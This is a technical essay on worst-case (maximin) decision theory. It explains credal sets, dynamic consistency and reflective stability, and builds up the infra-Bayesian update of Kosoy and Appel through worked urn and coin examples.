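# Dynamic consistency and reflective stability of infra-Bayesian and updateless worst-case agents

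## Worst-case choice and what it means to endorse one's future decisions

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. In the standard model, a precise agent has one probability distribution over the possible states of the world and picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the option's possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. A worst-case agent has a set of distributions and rates each option by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. Economists have used worst-case agents since the 1980s to model people who dislike betting at unknown odds. Around 2020, some AI alignment researchers began using them to model machines that act in environments too complex for the machines to describe.

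A worst-case agent that chooses more than once may settle on a plan, learn something the plan allowed for, and then prefer to do something else. If it foresees this, it has a reason to bind its later self or to rewrite that self's decision procedure. Two designs aim to remove this reason. The infra-Bayesian update keeps track of what the plan was worth in the cases that did not happen. Updateless choice keeps judging whole plans from the starting point, whatever the agent has observed since.

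### Credal sets and the worst expected value

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a version of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem. An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. In their worked example, the agent considers probabilities of drawing red from 1/4 to 5/12, as if it knew only that the urn held between 30 and 50 red balls.

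The agent assigns black an ordinary probability of 1/3. It has only a range of probabilities for red, and this is Knightian uncertainty, meaning that the agent assigns no single probability. Its credal set contains one distribution for each share of red in the range. A credal set is closed, so it includes the end points, and convex, so it includes every weighted average of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one fully definite opinion.

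The encyclopedia also gives a reason not to represent a belief with a single probability. A typical precise agent assigns probability 1/2 to heads both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin nobody has ever tossed, although only the first probability is based on evidence. Defenders of precision correctly reply that the agent learns differently about the two coins, since one more toss would change the second probability much more than the first. But this difference cannot justify preferring to bet on the tested coin, as many people do.

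Maximin expected utility is the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. For an option f, a utility function u and a credal set C, the value is

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)].

A bet that pays 1 on black is worth 40/120, and a bet that pays 1 on red is worth 30/120, its expected value with the fewest possible red balls. In *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences take this worst-case form exactly when they satisfy certain axioms, two of which differ from those of expected utility theory. Under the first, mixing two options with the same sure prize never changes their order, whereas expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third option. Under the second, an agent indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good. For example, bets on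 red and on yellow are worth 30/120 each, but an agent that lets a fair coin pick between them wins with probability 40/120, whatever the proportion of red to yellow balls.

Maximin expected utility ranks options by their worst expected value, which is usually much better than their worst outcome. Every bet on a colour can end in 0, so an agent that cared only about the worst outcome would swap the bet on black for a sure payment of 0.01. A maximin expected utility agent would want at least 1/3. The two rules coincide only when the credal set contains, for each outcome, a distribution that makes it certain.

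Now suppose that both bets also pay 1 on yellow. The bet on red wins on 80 balls whatever the mix, while the bet on black may win on as few as 70, so the agent that preferred black before now prefers red. No precise agent can strictly hold both preferences, because the first requires black to be more probable than red and the second requires the opposite. Many experimental subjects choose this way, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes some experiments in which the pattern was rarer than researchers usually suppose.

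### Environments that no hypothesis describes

In AI, the motive for worst-case choice comes from learning theory. A Bayesian learner starts with a class of hypotheses, each a full probabilistic description of its environment, and gives each a prior weight. If one of them is true, the learner's predictions converge on what happens. If none is true, that convergence is no longer guaranteed. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, argued that real agents never have a true hypothesis in their class. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent, and the world is not. A Bayesian in effect assigns probability 1 to the false claim that the world is computationally simple. The problem is worse when the environment contains the agent itself, or someone who is predicting it.

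A credal set can represent a partial hypothesis. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest may follow no computable rule. The matching credal set contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to those zeros, with no constraint on the other bits. Averaging the set into one distribution would lose this partiality, because the average assigns specific probabilities to every bit. An agent can still weigh many partial hypotheses with an ordinary prior. The value of a plan is then the weighted average of its worst-case values under each hypothesis, so the agent is pessimistic only about what each hypothesis leaves unspecified.

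This weakens the requirement on the hypothesis class but does not remove it. The agent now needs to be right about only some property of its environment, rather than all of it as the Bayesian did. If the environment violates every regularity the agent has thought of, the computed guarantee may not hold.

### Plans and later choices

An agent that judges one act at a time can choose differently from one that judges whole plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a puzzle that Adam Elga raised against imprecise belief. An agent knows nothing about the bias of a coin and will be offered two bets in a row. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet alone has a worst expected value of −10, so an agent that judges each by itself refuses both and gets 0. Accepting both earns 5 for certain, so maximin over plans forbids refusing both.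 Elga at first held that no decision rule for imprecise agents could forbid this, but later conceded that some can.

When the agent also learns things between choices, it needs a policy, which is a plan that specifies what to do after every possible history of observations. A policy's guarantee is its lowest expected utility over the set the agent considers.

Hanany and Klibanoff add one observation to the urn problem. The agent hears whether the drawn ball is yellow and, if it is not, bets on black or red for a prize of 1. A yellow ball pays 0 in the first decision tree and 1 in the second. The two trees are identical after the agent hears "not yellow".

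The most direct way to update a credal set is prior-by-prior updating, in which the agent conditions each distribution by Bayes' rule and keeps them all. With yellow excluded, 70 to 90 balls remain, 40 of them black, so the probability of black lies between 4/9 and 4/7 and that of red between 3/7 and 5/9. The lowest expected values are as follows.

| Point of evaluation | Bet on black | Bet on red |
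|---|---|---|
| Start of the first tree (yellow pays 0) | 40/120 | 30/120 |
| Start of the second tree (yellow pays 1) | 70/120 | 80/120 |
| After "not yellow", either tree | 4/9 ≈ 0.444 | 3/7 ≈ 0.429 |

An agent is dynamically consistent when its ranking of continuations after an observation agrees with its earlier ranking of the plans that contain them. The prior-by-prior updater is dynamically consistent in the first tree but not in the second, where it plans to bet on red and then bets on black.

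Consequentialism requires that a choice depend only on what can still happen (the term is unrelated to the ethical theory). The agent must therefore ignore past actions, forgone payoffs and events that did not occur (Galanis, 2021). The prior-by-prior updater satisfies consequentialism, since it bets on black in both trees. An agent that carried out its plan would bet on black in the first tree and on red in the second. It would be dynamically consistent but would violate consequentialism, because the two choices differ only in what a yellow ball would have paid.

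Galanis observes that the two requirements together underlie backward induction, the method of solving a decision tree from its last choices to its first, so giving up either one undermines that method. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, thinks the conflict is probably the largest conceptual obstacle to using models like maximin expected utility in economic analysis and advice. Hill also thinks the usual argument wrongly assumes that the agent plans for exactly the contingencies the theorist has drawn in the tree.

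The Alignment Forum's entry *reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when free to build a successor or modify its own code, it would only create an agent that thinks as it does in that respect. A machine that wants only paperclips is stable in its goal. A satisficer, which accepts any option above some threshold, is not stable in its way of choosing, because it might approve of a maximizer as readily as another satisficer. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a weaker test, under which an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it does not prefer to modify that other self. In this sense, an agent is reflectively stable if it could change its own decision procedure but sees nothing to gain by doing so. An agent that is indifferent to a rewrite meets this weaker definition but not the Alignment Forum's.

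At the start of the second tree, the prior-by-prior updater can foresee that it will bet on black, which leaves it with a guarantee of 70/120. Betting on red instead would raise the guarantee to 80/120, so the agent would pay anything less than 1/12 of the prize to rewrite the rule it is going to use. In the first tree it would pay nothing. LessWrong's entry *updateless decision theory* notes that dynamically inconsistent AI systems have an incentive to modify themselves, and that doing so carries its own risks.

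A dynamically consistent agent can still lack reflective stability. For example, if someone pays a bonus to every agent written in a certain programming language, a dynamically consistent agent written in another language has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with a fairness assumption, under which two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. A rewrite can then benefit the agent only by changing its outward behaviour.

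### Why an expected value splits and a minimum does not

A precise agent that conditions by Bayes' rule is both dynamically consistent and consequentialist in ordinary trees. The reason is a piece of arithmetic. For a policy π and the possible observations o,

E_p[u(π)] = Σ_o p(o) · E_p[u(π) | o].

The agent's choice after one observation affects only that observation's term in the sum. It can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately, and the weight p(o), if positive, does not change which continuation is best. An agent that waits, conditions on o and then maximizes picks a continuation that an optimal plan could have contained. Payoffs on other branches add the same amount to every plan being compared, so the agent can ignore them. Siniscalchi's *Bayesian Updating for General Maxmin Expected Utility Preferences* (2001) describes this property as separability across events.

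A precise agent that is sure the urn holds 45 red balls and 35 yellow gives red a 45/120 chance of winning in the first tree and black 40/120. In the second tree the yellow balls add 35/120 to each bet, so red still leads by 5/120. After learning "not yellow", the agent uses Bayes' rule to give red a probability of 45/85, and it bets on red as planned. Hanany and Klibanoff say that consistency comes "for free" for such agents. They also show that an expected utility agent loses consistency if it updates by any other rule.

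In an ordinary tree, no branch depends on what the agent would do in another. If a predictor pays the agent after tails according to what the agent would have done after heads, the terms for the two branches are no longer separate, and even a precise agent can later reject its own best plan.

A worst-case agent loses the separation in ordinary trees too. It takes the minimum after adding up the branches, and in general

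min_p Σ_o p(o) · E_p[u(π) | o] ≥ Σ_o min_p p(o) · E_p[u(π) | o].

The two sides are equal only if a single distribution is the worst one in every branch. In the second tree, the plan to bet on red does worst on the "not yellow" branch when there are 30 red balls, and worst on the yellow branch when there are 30 yellow balls. No urn in the credal set has both. Adding the separate minima gives 60/120, but the plan's true guarantee is 80/120, because an urn with one fewer red ball has one more yellow ball. The plan to bet on black has no such offset, so both calculations give 70/120. Black is therefore better by 70 to 60 when the minima are taken branch by branch, but red is better by 80 to 70 when whole plans are compared.

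When the agent updates prior by prior, it discards the yellow branch and the hedge that branch provided. It also divides by the probability of hearing "not yellow", which varies across the set of priors. This kind of updating still satisfies a weakened form of dynamic consistency that covers only comparisons between an uncertain option and a sure one. Siniscalchi characterizes the updating by this condition together with consequentialism. Both bets on the urn are uncertain, so the weakened form does not prevent the reversal.

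The agent at the start of the second tree could repair itself in more than one way. It could keep its credal set and bind its later self to bet on red. It could also replace the set with the precise distribution with 45 red balls, which leads to the same bet and the same guarantee. But that successor would also bet on red in the first tree, where the guarantee would fall from 40/120 to 30/120. A distribution with 40 balls of each colour makes the two bets tie in both trees, so it doesn't help the agent choose in either. The first repair changes how the agent updates but preserves its imprecision. If that repair is available in general, would a worst-case agent that can rewrite itself keep its imprecision?

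## The argument that a worst-case agent would rewrite itself

One argument holds that a worst-case agent would not remain one. Once it starts changing its decision procedure to keep to its plans, the obvious model to copy is the precise agent, which already keeps to its plans in ordinary decision trees. This argument is strong because it appeals only to what the agent already values. The agent needs only to foresee its later choices and have some means of controlling them. It does not have to be persuaded that averages matter more than guarantees, or tricked with a series of bets.

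### The coin example

Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism with a small problem about a coin, and a reader of their work suggested a version with one payoff changed. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has Knightian uncertainty about which:

- In COPY, the agent earns 1 if it names the side the coin shows and 0 if it names the other side.
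- In REVERSE HEADS, the agent earns 0.5 when the coin lands tails, whatever it says. When the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads".

The credal set contains both environments and every probabilistic mixture of the two. A plan never does worse under a mixture than in the worse of the two environments, so the agent can find any plan's guarantee by checking only COPY and REVERSE HEADS. If the agent gives definite answers, it has four plans.

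| Plan | Expected utility in COPY | Expected utility in REVERSE HEADS | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers "always tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2, so prior-by-prior updating leaves the agent as uncertain about its environment as before. Saying "heads" will earn 1 in COPY and 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" will earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so the agent says "heads". If the coin had landed tails, it would have said "tails", which earns at least 0.5. The agent therefore matches the coin, which guarantees an expected reward of only 0.3, while "always tails" guarantees 0.5.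 Before the toss, it would give up as much as 0.2 in reward for a device that forced it to say "tails" after heads.

In the urn problem, part of the trouble came from dividing by a probability that varied across the credal set. Here that probability doesn't vary, and the whole reversal comes from ignoring the tails branch, where the plan earns more in COPY than in REVERSE HEADS. In Kosoy and Appel's original version, saying "heads" after heads earned 0 in REVERSE HEADS, so the updated agent was indifferent between the two answers. With the extra 0.1, it prefers the answer its plan rules out.

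The reader who suggested the change thought the agent was right to say "heads" once it had seen heads. But the argument for self-modification does not depend on which judgement is wiser. The earlier self disagrees with the later one, and only the earlier self can bind the other.

It might seem that the conflict arises only because the agent has to give a definite answer. Suppose instead that after heads it can say "heads" with some probability q, and that after tails it still says "tails". Before the toss, such a plan is worth

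- 0.5 + 0.5q in COPY, and
- 0.75 − 0.45q in REVERSE HEADS.

The first value rises with q and the second falls, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal. That happens at q = 5/19 (about 0.26), where the guarantee is 12/19 (about 0.632). Randomizing this way guarantees more than any of the four definite plans.

After seeing heads, however, the updated agent compares only what it can still earn, which is q in COPY and 1 − 0.9q in REVERSE HEADS. These are equal at q = 10/19, so the agent says "heads" twice as often as it planned to. Evaluated from the start, a plan with q = 10/19 guarantees only 0.513. The agent would still sacrifice up to about 0.118 to bind itself, down from 0.2.

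The benefit of randomizing also depends on the environment being unable to react to the random outcome. Kosoy and Appel worked with deterministic policies partly to avoid assuming this. A machine's random number generator may be biased, or something else in the machine's surroundings may be able to read it. An agent that cannot rely on its own randomness loses the full 0.2.

### Paying to avoid free information

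The agent could also protect its plan by refusing to look at the coin. If it answers without looking, it can guarantee 0.5 by saying "tails". If it looks, it will match the coin, which guarantees only 0.3. An agent limited to definite answers would therefore give up as much as 0.2 of its payoff to avoid seeing the coin, even though looking has no penalty and the coin helps determine the payoffs.

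A precise agent never does this in an ordinary tree, provided it is sure that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* traces the standard argument to a 1967 paper by I. J. Good. After any observation, a precise agent can still do whatever it would have done without looking, and it does something else only when that has a higher expected utility given the observation. Looking therefore cannot lower its overall expected utility, which is the average of its expected utilities after each possible observation.

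A worst-case agent that updates prior by prior also changes its choice only when the change looks better after the observation. But improving the worst case on one branch can worsen the worst case of the whole plan, as happens when the agent says "heads" after seeing heads. If the agent can randomize, it will look at the coin after all, because 0.513 is slightly better than the 0.5 it can guarantee without looking. It then gains 0.013, while an agent that kept to its plan would gain 0.132 from the same information.

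The effect is most striking in cases of dilation, where the interval of probabilities for an event becomes wider whatever the agent observes. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) describes two patients, Oreta and Tang, in a clinical trial. One will get treatment I and the other treatment II, with both assignments equally likely. Before the assignment, the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is 1/2, by symmetry. After learning who got which treatment, an agent that knows nothing about the treatments can say only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

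Let t be the probability that the patient on treatment I improves more. Before the assignment, Oreta's chance is t/2 + (1 − t)/2, which is 1/2 for every t. Afterwards, the chance is t if Oreta got treatment I and 1 − t if Oreta got treatment II. For any single value of t, one assignment raises Oreta's chance and the other lowers it by the same amount, as Bayes' rule requires. But the agent's set includes every value of t, so under either assignment Oreta's possible chances spread out from 1/2 in both directions.

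Suppose the agent can pay 0.45 for a bet that returns 1 if Oreta improves more. Before the assignment, the bet's worst-case expected value, net of the price, is 0.05, so the agent would accept. After either assignment, that value is −0.45, so the agent declines. If the agent expects to hear the assignment before it decides, it would pay up to 0.05 to avoid hearing it.

Dilation cannot happen to an agent with one precise distribution, which makes it a natural argument for precision. Gong and Meng also show that an agent who updates prior by prior, which they call the generalized Bayes rule, learns nothing when it starts without prior information, however strong the data. Still, they do not recommend giving up imprecise models, which they think are unavoidable even in basic statistics. They think the puzzles arise because the model leaves out a relationship required for updating. In the trial,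 this is the relationship between treatment and improvement.

Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant to what the agent is trying to predict. Ignoring the information also avoids dilation, but it is a rather crude remedy. In the coin example, an agent that ignores the coin keeps its guarantee of 0.5 but gives up the chance of 0.632.

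Not every credal set produces the conflict. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) proves that any rule that is worst-case optimal after the observation is also worst-case optimal before it, provided the set includes every combination of its probabilities for the observation with its probabilities conditional on what is observed. The set in the coin example fails this condition because it leaves out the environment that behaves like COPY after tails and like REVERSE HEADS after heads.

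Precise agents can also be averse to free information. Neth shows that rationality can require an expected utility maximizer to refuse free, relevant information if the agent is uncertain whether it will update by Bayes' rule. For example, a precise agent that expects to overreact to a piece of news may do better not to hear it. Like the worst-case agent, it has reason to stay ignorant because it does not trust what it will do with the information.

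### Soares's case against the rule

In 2014 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, wrote a series of essays on maximin expected utility, which the essays call the MMEU rule. The last of them, *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), rejects it. The series grew out of a conversation with a defender of the rule, whom Soares calls Sir Percy. Percy considers a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and two bets:

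- Bet 1 costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if the coin came up heads.
- Bet 2 costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if it came up tails.

A precise agent that gives heads a probability of 1/2 expects to make 5 cents on either bet. In the worst case, Percy expects to lose 6 cents on either bet. As in Elga's puzzle, Percy refuses each bet alone but accepts the pair, which makes 10 cents for certain. No single probability of heads explains both refusals, because a precise agent refuses bet 1 only if that probability is at most 5/11 and refuses bet 2 only if it is at least 6/11.

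Soares first responded that the precise agent will end up richer. Percy replied that this happens only when one of the bets goes away, and that he does better in the worst case. Soares thought it quite reasonable to expect bets to go away, because every choice in life is a kind of bet and opportunities often pass.

Soares then asked what a precise agent would have to be like to choose as Percy does, and described two such agents, one with an odd belief and one with odd preferences. Paranoid Perry believes that nature picks the coin's bias after Perry has picked a bet, and always picks the worst bias in the range. Perry believes this even about a coin that has already landed. Cautious Caul thinks that every bias in the range is real in some part of the world, with a copy of Caul facing it there, and cares only about whichever copy has the worst odds. Both agents maximize expected utility given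 their own beliefs and preferences, and both refuse each bet alone but accept the pair. Soares concludes that if a precise agent must be this strange to imitate the rule, then the rule itself is strange.

Soares gives the example of a tennis match in which one player would beat the other 99 times out of 100, but the agent has no idea which player is better. A bookmaker offers odds of two to one on whichever player the agent picks. A precise agent that thinks each player equally likely to be the better one expects to gain 50 cents for every dollar it stakes. Perry and Caul refuse the bet because the player they pick might be the one with a 1% chance of winning. If the better player were certain to win, they would refuse odds as high as a billion to one.

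This example is less damaging if the agent can choose the player at random. Choosing by a fair coin wins half the time whichever player is better, so the plan is worth 50 cents per dollar under every distribution in the credal set, and maximin expected utility recommends accepting the bookmaker's offer. A prior-by-prior updater wants to withdraw only after the coin has picked a player, when it sees that the chance of winning may be 1%. So part of what seems absurd here is the dynamic inconsistency already described. Perry might still refuse if nature can decide who is better after the coin lands, but a worst-case agent that judges plans does not have to assume that nature can do this.

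If the bookmaker chooses the player, randomizing doesn't help, and the worst-case agent refuses the bet as long as its credal set stays the same. This will seem a serious fault to someone who thinks ignorance about two players justifies treating them as equally likely to win, but not to someone who doubts that ignorance justifies any particular probability.

*Knightian uncertainty* also argues that the rule fails to make an agent cautious. The agent, Perry, faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B pays $2 or $10. In the worse box, drawer A loses $1,000 with probability 99% but still has a higher expected value than drawer B. Perry assumes that it faces the worse box, opens drawer A and nearly always loses $1,000. Soares argues that the rule makes an agent defensive about one kind of uncertainty but leaves it free to gamble on the rest.

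That description of the rule is accurate, but a precise agent that was sure it faced the worse box would also open drawer A. The game is an argument against adopting maximin expected utility to avoid ruinous gambles. Soares sensibly advises people with that aim to put the caution into the utility function instead, by giving ruinous losses a very low utility. But this change does not provide the guarantees that Kosoy wanted from the rule.

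Soares's deepest objection is that the rule treats the agent's lack of knowledge as a feature of the world. Perry remains certain that nature is hostile, however favorable its outcomes are. The objection applies to an agent whose credal set never narrows, but it applies less to an infra-Bayesian agent, whose prior over partial hypotheses lets it learn that its environment is more regular than the worst of them allows.

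None of these objections gives a worst-case agent a reason to rewrite itself. They rest on the rule's average results, or on how reasonable it seems to someone who does not use it. Soares ends the series by imagining an argument with an agent like Caul, which replies that it simply cares about the world with the worst odds. Soares does not claim that the agent would want to change.

### Is the fault in the rule or in the updating?

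A commenter on Soares's first essay supplied the missing argument, using Percy's two bets. Suppose that a fair coin will decide which bet Percy gets, and that Percy has to accept or refuse before the toss. If h is the probability that the mysterious coin came up heads, the expected gain from accepting is

½(1.10h − 0.50) + ½(1.10(1 − h) − 0.50) = 0.05.

The unknown h cancels out, so accepting is worth 5 cents under every distribution, and Percy accepts. But if Percy sees the fair coin first, the bet is bet 1 or bet 2, and Percy refuses both. Percy would rather not see the fair coin, and given the chance would self-modify to accept the bet after seeing it. The commenter concluded that maximin expected utility is not stable under reflection.

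Another reader doubted that the uncertainty cancels, since Percy will end up with only one of the two bets. It does cancel in the calculation, because Percy chooses before knowing which bet it will be. The example has the same structure as the clinical trial. The bet's probability of winning is exactly 1/2 before the fair coin lands, but lies between 0.4 and 0.6 after either result.

Another reply was that the problem seems to lie in updating, not in the rule. An agent could apply maximin expected utility to whole strategies and carry out the best one, as updateless choice requires. It would accept the bet before or after seeing the fair coin, so on this account it would have nothing to fix. The first commenter objected that such an agent would just act like some precise agent, since it never updates and so would have no aversion to unknown odds if that aversion shows up only in updating.

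The defender of the updateless version answered with three possible worlds. In one the agent gets only bet 1, in another only bet 2, and in the third the world splits into two copies with a different bet in each. The agent can work out which world it is in before choosing a strategy. It refuses in the first two worlds, where accepting has a worst expected result of a 6-cent loss, and accepts in the third, where the two copies together average a gain of 5 cents whatever h is. No precise agent with one fixed probability of heads would refuse in both of the first two worlds. But for each world taken alone, some precise agent would act exactly as the updateless agent does.

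The defender was right that the aversion can survive without the inconsistency, though the first commenter correctly noted that it can be hard to see in a single problem, where some precise agent may behave the same way. But an agent that rewrites itself before it knows which problems it will meet has to choose a procedure for all of them. If it adopts one fixed probability, then in at least one of the first two worlds it will accept a bet that it now wants to refuse.

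The coin example supports the same conclusion. The agent there could turn itself into a precise agent that gives COPY a probability of 0.4. After heads, this successor expects 0.6 from saying "tails" and 0.46 from saying "heads", so it says "tails" and guarantees 0.5. The agent could guarantee the same 0.5 by binding itself to "always tails" and leaving its credal set alone. If it can randomize, binding itself to the best plan guarantees 0.632, while the precise successor still says "tails" every time and guarantees only 0.5. An agent that updates prior by prior does have a reason to rewrite itself, and it can measure the gain by its own standard. But the gain comes from keeping to its plan, and becoming precise is only one way to do that.

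## The infra-Bayesian update

An agent that binds itself to a plan has to foresee every occasion on which it might stray. Kosoy and Appel wanted an update rule that would make binding unnecessary, so that an agent could learn from each observation, choose afresh, and still act as it had planned. Prior-by-prior updating fails at this because it discards the probability each distribution assigned to the observation and how well the agent's plan would have done if the observation had been different.

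### What a set of distributions leaves out

A credal set might consist of two distributions, p₁ and p₂, and their mixtures. Suppose the agent observes something to which p₁ assigned probability 0.5 and p₂ assigned 0.01. Prior-by-prior updating conditions both distributions and then treats them equally, although p₁ gave the observation fifty times the probability that p₂ did. A precise agent with a prior over the two would multiply its odds on p₁ by fifty. A worst-case agent has no such odds, so it needs some other way to record the difference.

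It can do so by skipping the last step of Bayes' rule. Conditioning first removes everything that the observation rules out and then scales up what remains until the probabilities add up to 1. If the agent leaves out the scaling, p₁ becomes a measure with a total weight of 0.5, and p₂ becomes one with a total weight of 0.01. (A measure is like a probability distribution, except that its weights can add up to any non-negative number.)

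On its own, this change makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1, so a measure with total weight 0.01 cannot give an option a value above 0.01. The worst case would therefore usually fall under p₂, the distribution that gave the observation a low probability. The agent has left out the other 99% of p₂, which also contributed to the value of its plan.

Say the agent now has two options. Option A has an expected utility of 0.9 under p₁ and 0 under p₂, while option B has 0.1 under p₁ and 1 under p₂. If the observation had been different, the agent's plan would have had an expected utility of 0.6 under either distribution. The off-history value is this expected utility multiplied by the probability of a different observation, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 under p₁ and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 under p₂.

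| Quantity the agent compares | Option A (p₁, p₂) | Option B (p₁, p₂) | Better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility given the observation | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 1 | B |
| The same, times the observation's probability | 0.45, 0 | 0.05, 0.01 | B |
| The same, plus the off-history value | 0.75, 0.594 | 0.35, 0.604 | A |

The last row gives the values of whole plans, so the agent would have planned to take A. Under p₂ the choice hardly matters, because the agent was so unlikely to face it.

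The agent cannot simply drop p₂, because p₂ can still affect which option it would have planned to take. If the plan would have earned 1 in the other cases under p₁ and 0 under p₂, the totals under p₁ and p₂ would be 0.95 and 0 for A, and 0.55 and 0.01 for B. The agent would then have planned to take B, because its worst-case total is 0.01 rather than 0. The agent needs both the weight and the off-history value to find the planned option.

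### A-measures and infradistributions

Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each distribution with a pair (m, b), which they call an a-measure. Here m is a measure over histories, and b is a non-negative number that records expected utility from histories that did not occur. If f gives the utility of each history, the pair assigns it the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the utilities weighted by m. The "a" stands for "affine", because this value is a linear function of f plus a constant.

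For a set B of such pairs, the expectation of f is

E_B(f) = inf over (m, b) in B of [m(f) + b].

The infimum, or greatest lower bound, corresponds to the minimum in maximin expected utility. A credal set is the special case in which every m is a probability distribution and every b is 0.

Two different sets can give the same expectation for every f. To get one standard set for each pattern of expectations, Kosoy and Appel make the set closed and convex and add every pair that could never lower a worst case. For example, if (m, b) is in the set, they can subtract 0.2 from the weight of some history and add 0.2 to b. No history has a utility above 1, so the new pair's value is never lower than the old one's. Subtracting enough weight makes a history's weight negative, so the completed set also contains signed measures, with b always large enough to make up for the negative part. These extra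 pairs don't change the worst case, because the pairs that determine it have no negative weights.

An infradistribution is a set completed in this way that also satisfies a continuity condition and two equations, E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1. The equations replace the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. They mean that the worst-case value of an option is 0 if it earns 0 in every history, and 1 if it earns 1 in every history.

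There is a second way to describe the same object. As a function of f, the expectation never falls when utilities rise, and it is concave:

E(tf + (1 − t)g) ≥ t·E(f) + (1 − t)·E(g), for t between 0 and 1.

Concavity means that a mixture of two options is worth at least the corresponding average of their values. In the urn problem, the even mixture of bets on red and yellow was worth more than either bet. Kosoy and Appel also prove the converse, that every concave, monotone and suitably continuous functional that takes 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 comes from exactly one infradistribution. That infradistribution contains all the pairs (m, b) for which m(f) + b is at least the functional's value for every f. The correspondence is a case of Legendre–Fenchel duality, a standard tool of convex analysis.

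For a single probability distribution, the functional is linear, so the inequality becomes an equation. An infradistribution differs from a probability distribution only in that its expectation is concave rather than linear. This is why many notions from probability theory, such as products, mixtures and conditioning, carry over.

### The update, step by step

To update on an observed history o, the agent needs its utility function U and also σ, the part of its policy that covers histories not beginning with o. It applies four steps to every pair (m, b) in its set:

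1. Cut m down to the histories that begin with o, without rescaling it.
2. Work out the expected utility that m gave to all the other histories when the agent follows σ, and add it to b.
3. Subtract the floor F from b. The floor is the lowest b in the set after step 2, or equivalently the guarantee the agent would have if everything after o earned 0.
4. Divide both parts of the pair by the scale S. The scale is the guarantee the agent would have if everything after o earned 1, minus the floor.

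As a formula, with m|o for the cut measure and m(U off o) for the expected utility from the other histories,

(m, b) → (1/S) · (m|o, b + m(U off o) − F).

In the coin example, the agent sees heads, and σ is its plan to say "tails" after tails. Tails has probability 0.5 in both environments, and the plan would have earned the agent 1 after tails in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so the off-history values are 0.5 and 0.25. The floor is the lower of these, 0.25. If everything after heads earned 1, the plan would be worth 1 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The scale is the lower of these minus the floor, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

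| | COPY | REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|
| Weight left after cutting to heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b after adding the off-history value | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| b after subtracting the floor | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight after dividing by the scale | 1 | 1 |
| b after dividing by the scale | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value of saying "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Value of saying "heads" | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 |

The updated worst-case value is 0.5 for "tails" and 0.1 for "heads", so the agent says "tails", as it planned. The 1.5 is allowed because the normalization limits only worst-case values. Prior-by-prior updating would give the same two measures but set both values of b to 0. The infra-Bayesian update instead gives COPY a b of 0.5, because the plan was already doing well there.

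The update also works if the agent can randomize. When the agent says "heads" with probability q, the updated value is q + 0.5 in COPY and 1 − 0.9q in REVERSE HEADS. These are equal at q = 5/19, the probability in the best randomized plan.

After the update, no credal set represents the agent's preferences. Suppose one option earns 0 in COPY and 0.6 in REVERSE HEADS, and another earns 0.3 and 0.55. With COPY's head start of 0.5, their worst cases are 0.5 and 0.55, so the agent prefers the second. If the options' payoffs are halved but the head start is not, the worst cases become 0.3 and 0.275, and the agent prefers the first. Under maximin expected utility, halving the payoffs could not change the order, because it amounts to mixing each option with a sure payoff of 0. An agent that starts with a credal set and wants to keep to its plans therefore needs a richer kind of belief once it learns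 something.

### Why the later choice agrees with the plan

Multiplying each updated value by the scale and adding the floor gives back the guarantees that the agent calculated before the toss:

- 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the guarantee of "always tails".
- 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, the guarantee of matching the coin.

This holds in general. Let ρ be a continuation, meaning a plan for what to do after o. Write V(σ, ρ) for the guarantee of the whole policy and V_o(ρ) for the worst-case value of the continuation after the update. Then

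V(σ, ρ) = F + S · V_o(ρ).

A pair (m, b) gives the whole policy a value of m(U) + b, which is the expected utility from histories that begin with o, plus the expected utility from all other histories, plus b. The first two steps of the update move the middle term into b without changing the total. The last two steps subtract F from the total and divide the result by S. F and S are the same for every pair, so the worst pair stays the worst. The minimum after the update is therefore (V(σ, ρ) − F)/S, and rearranging gives the identity.

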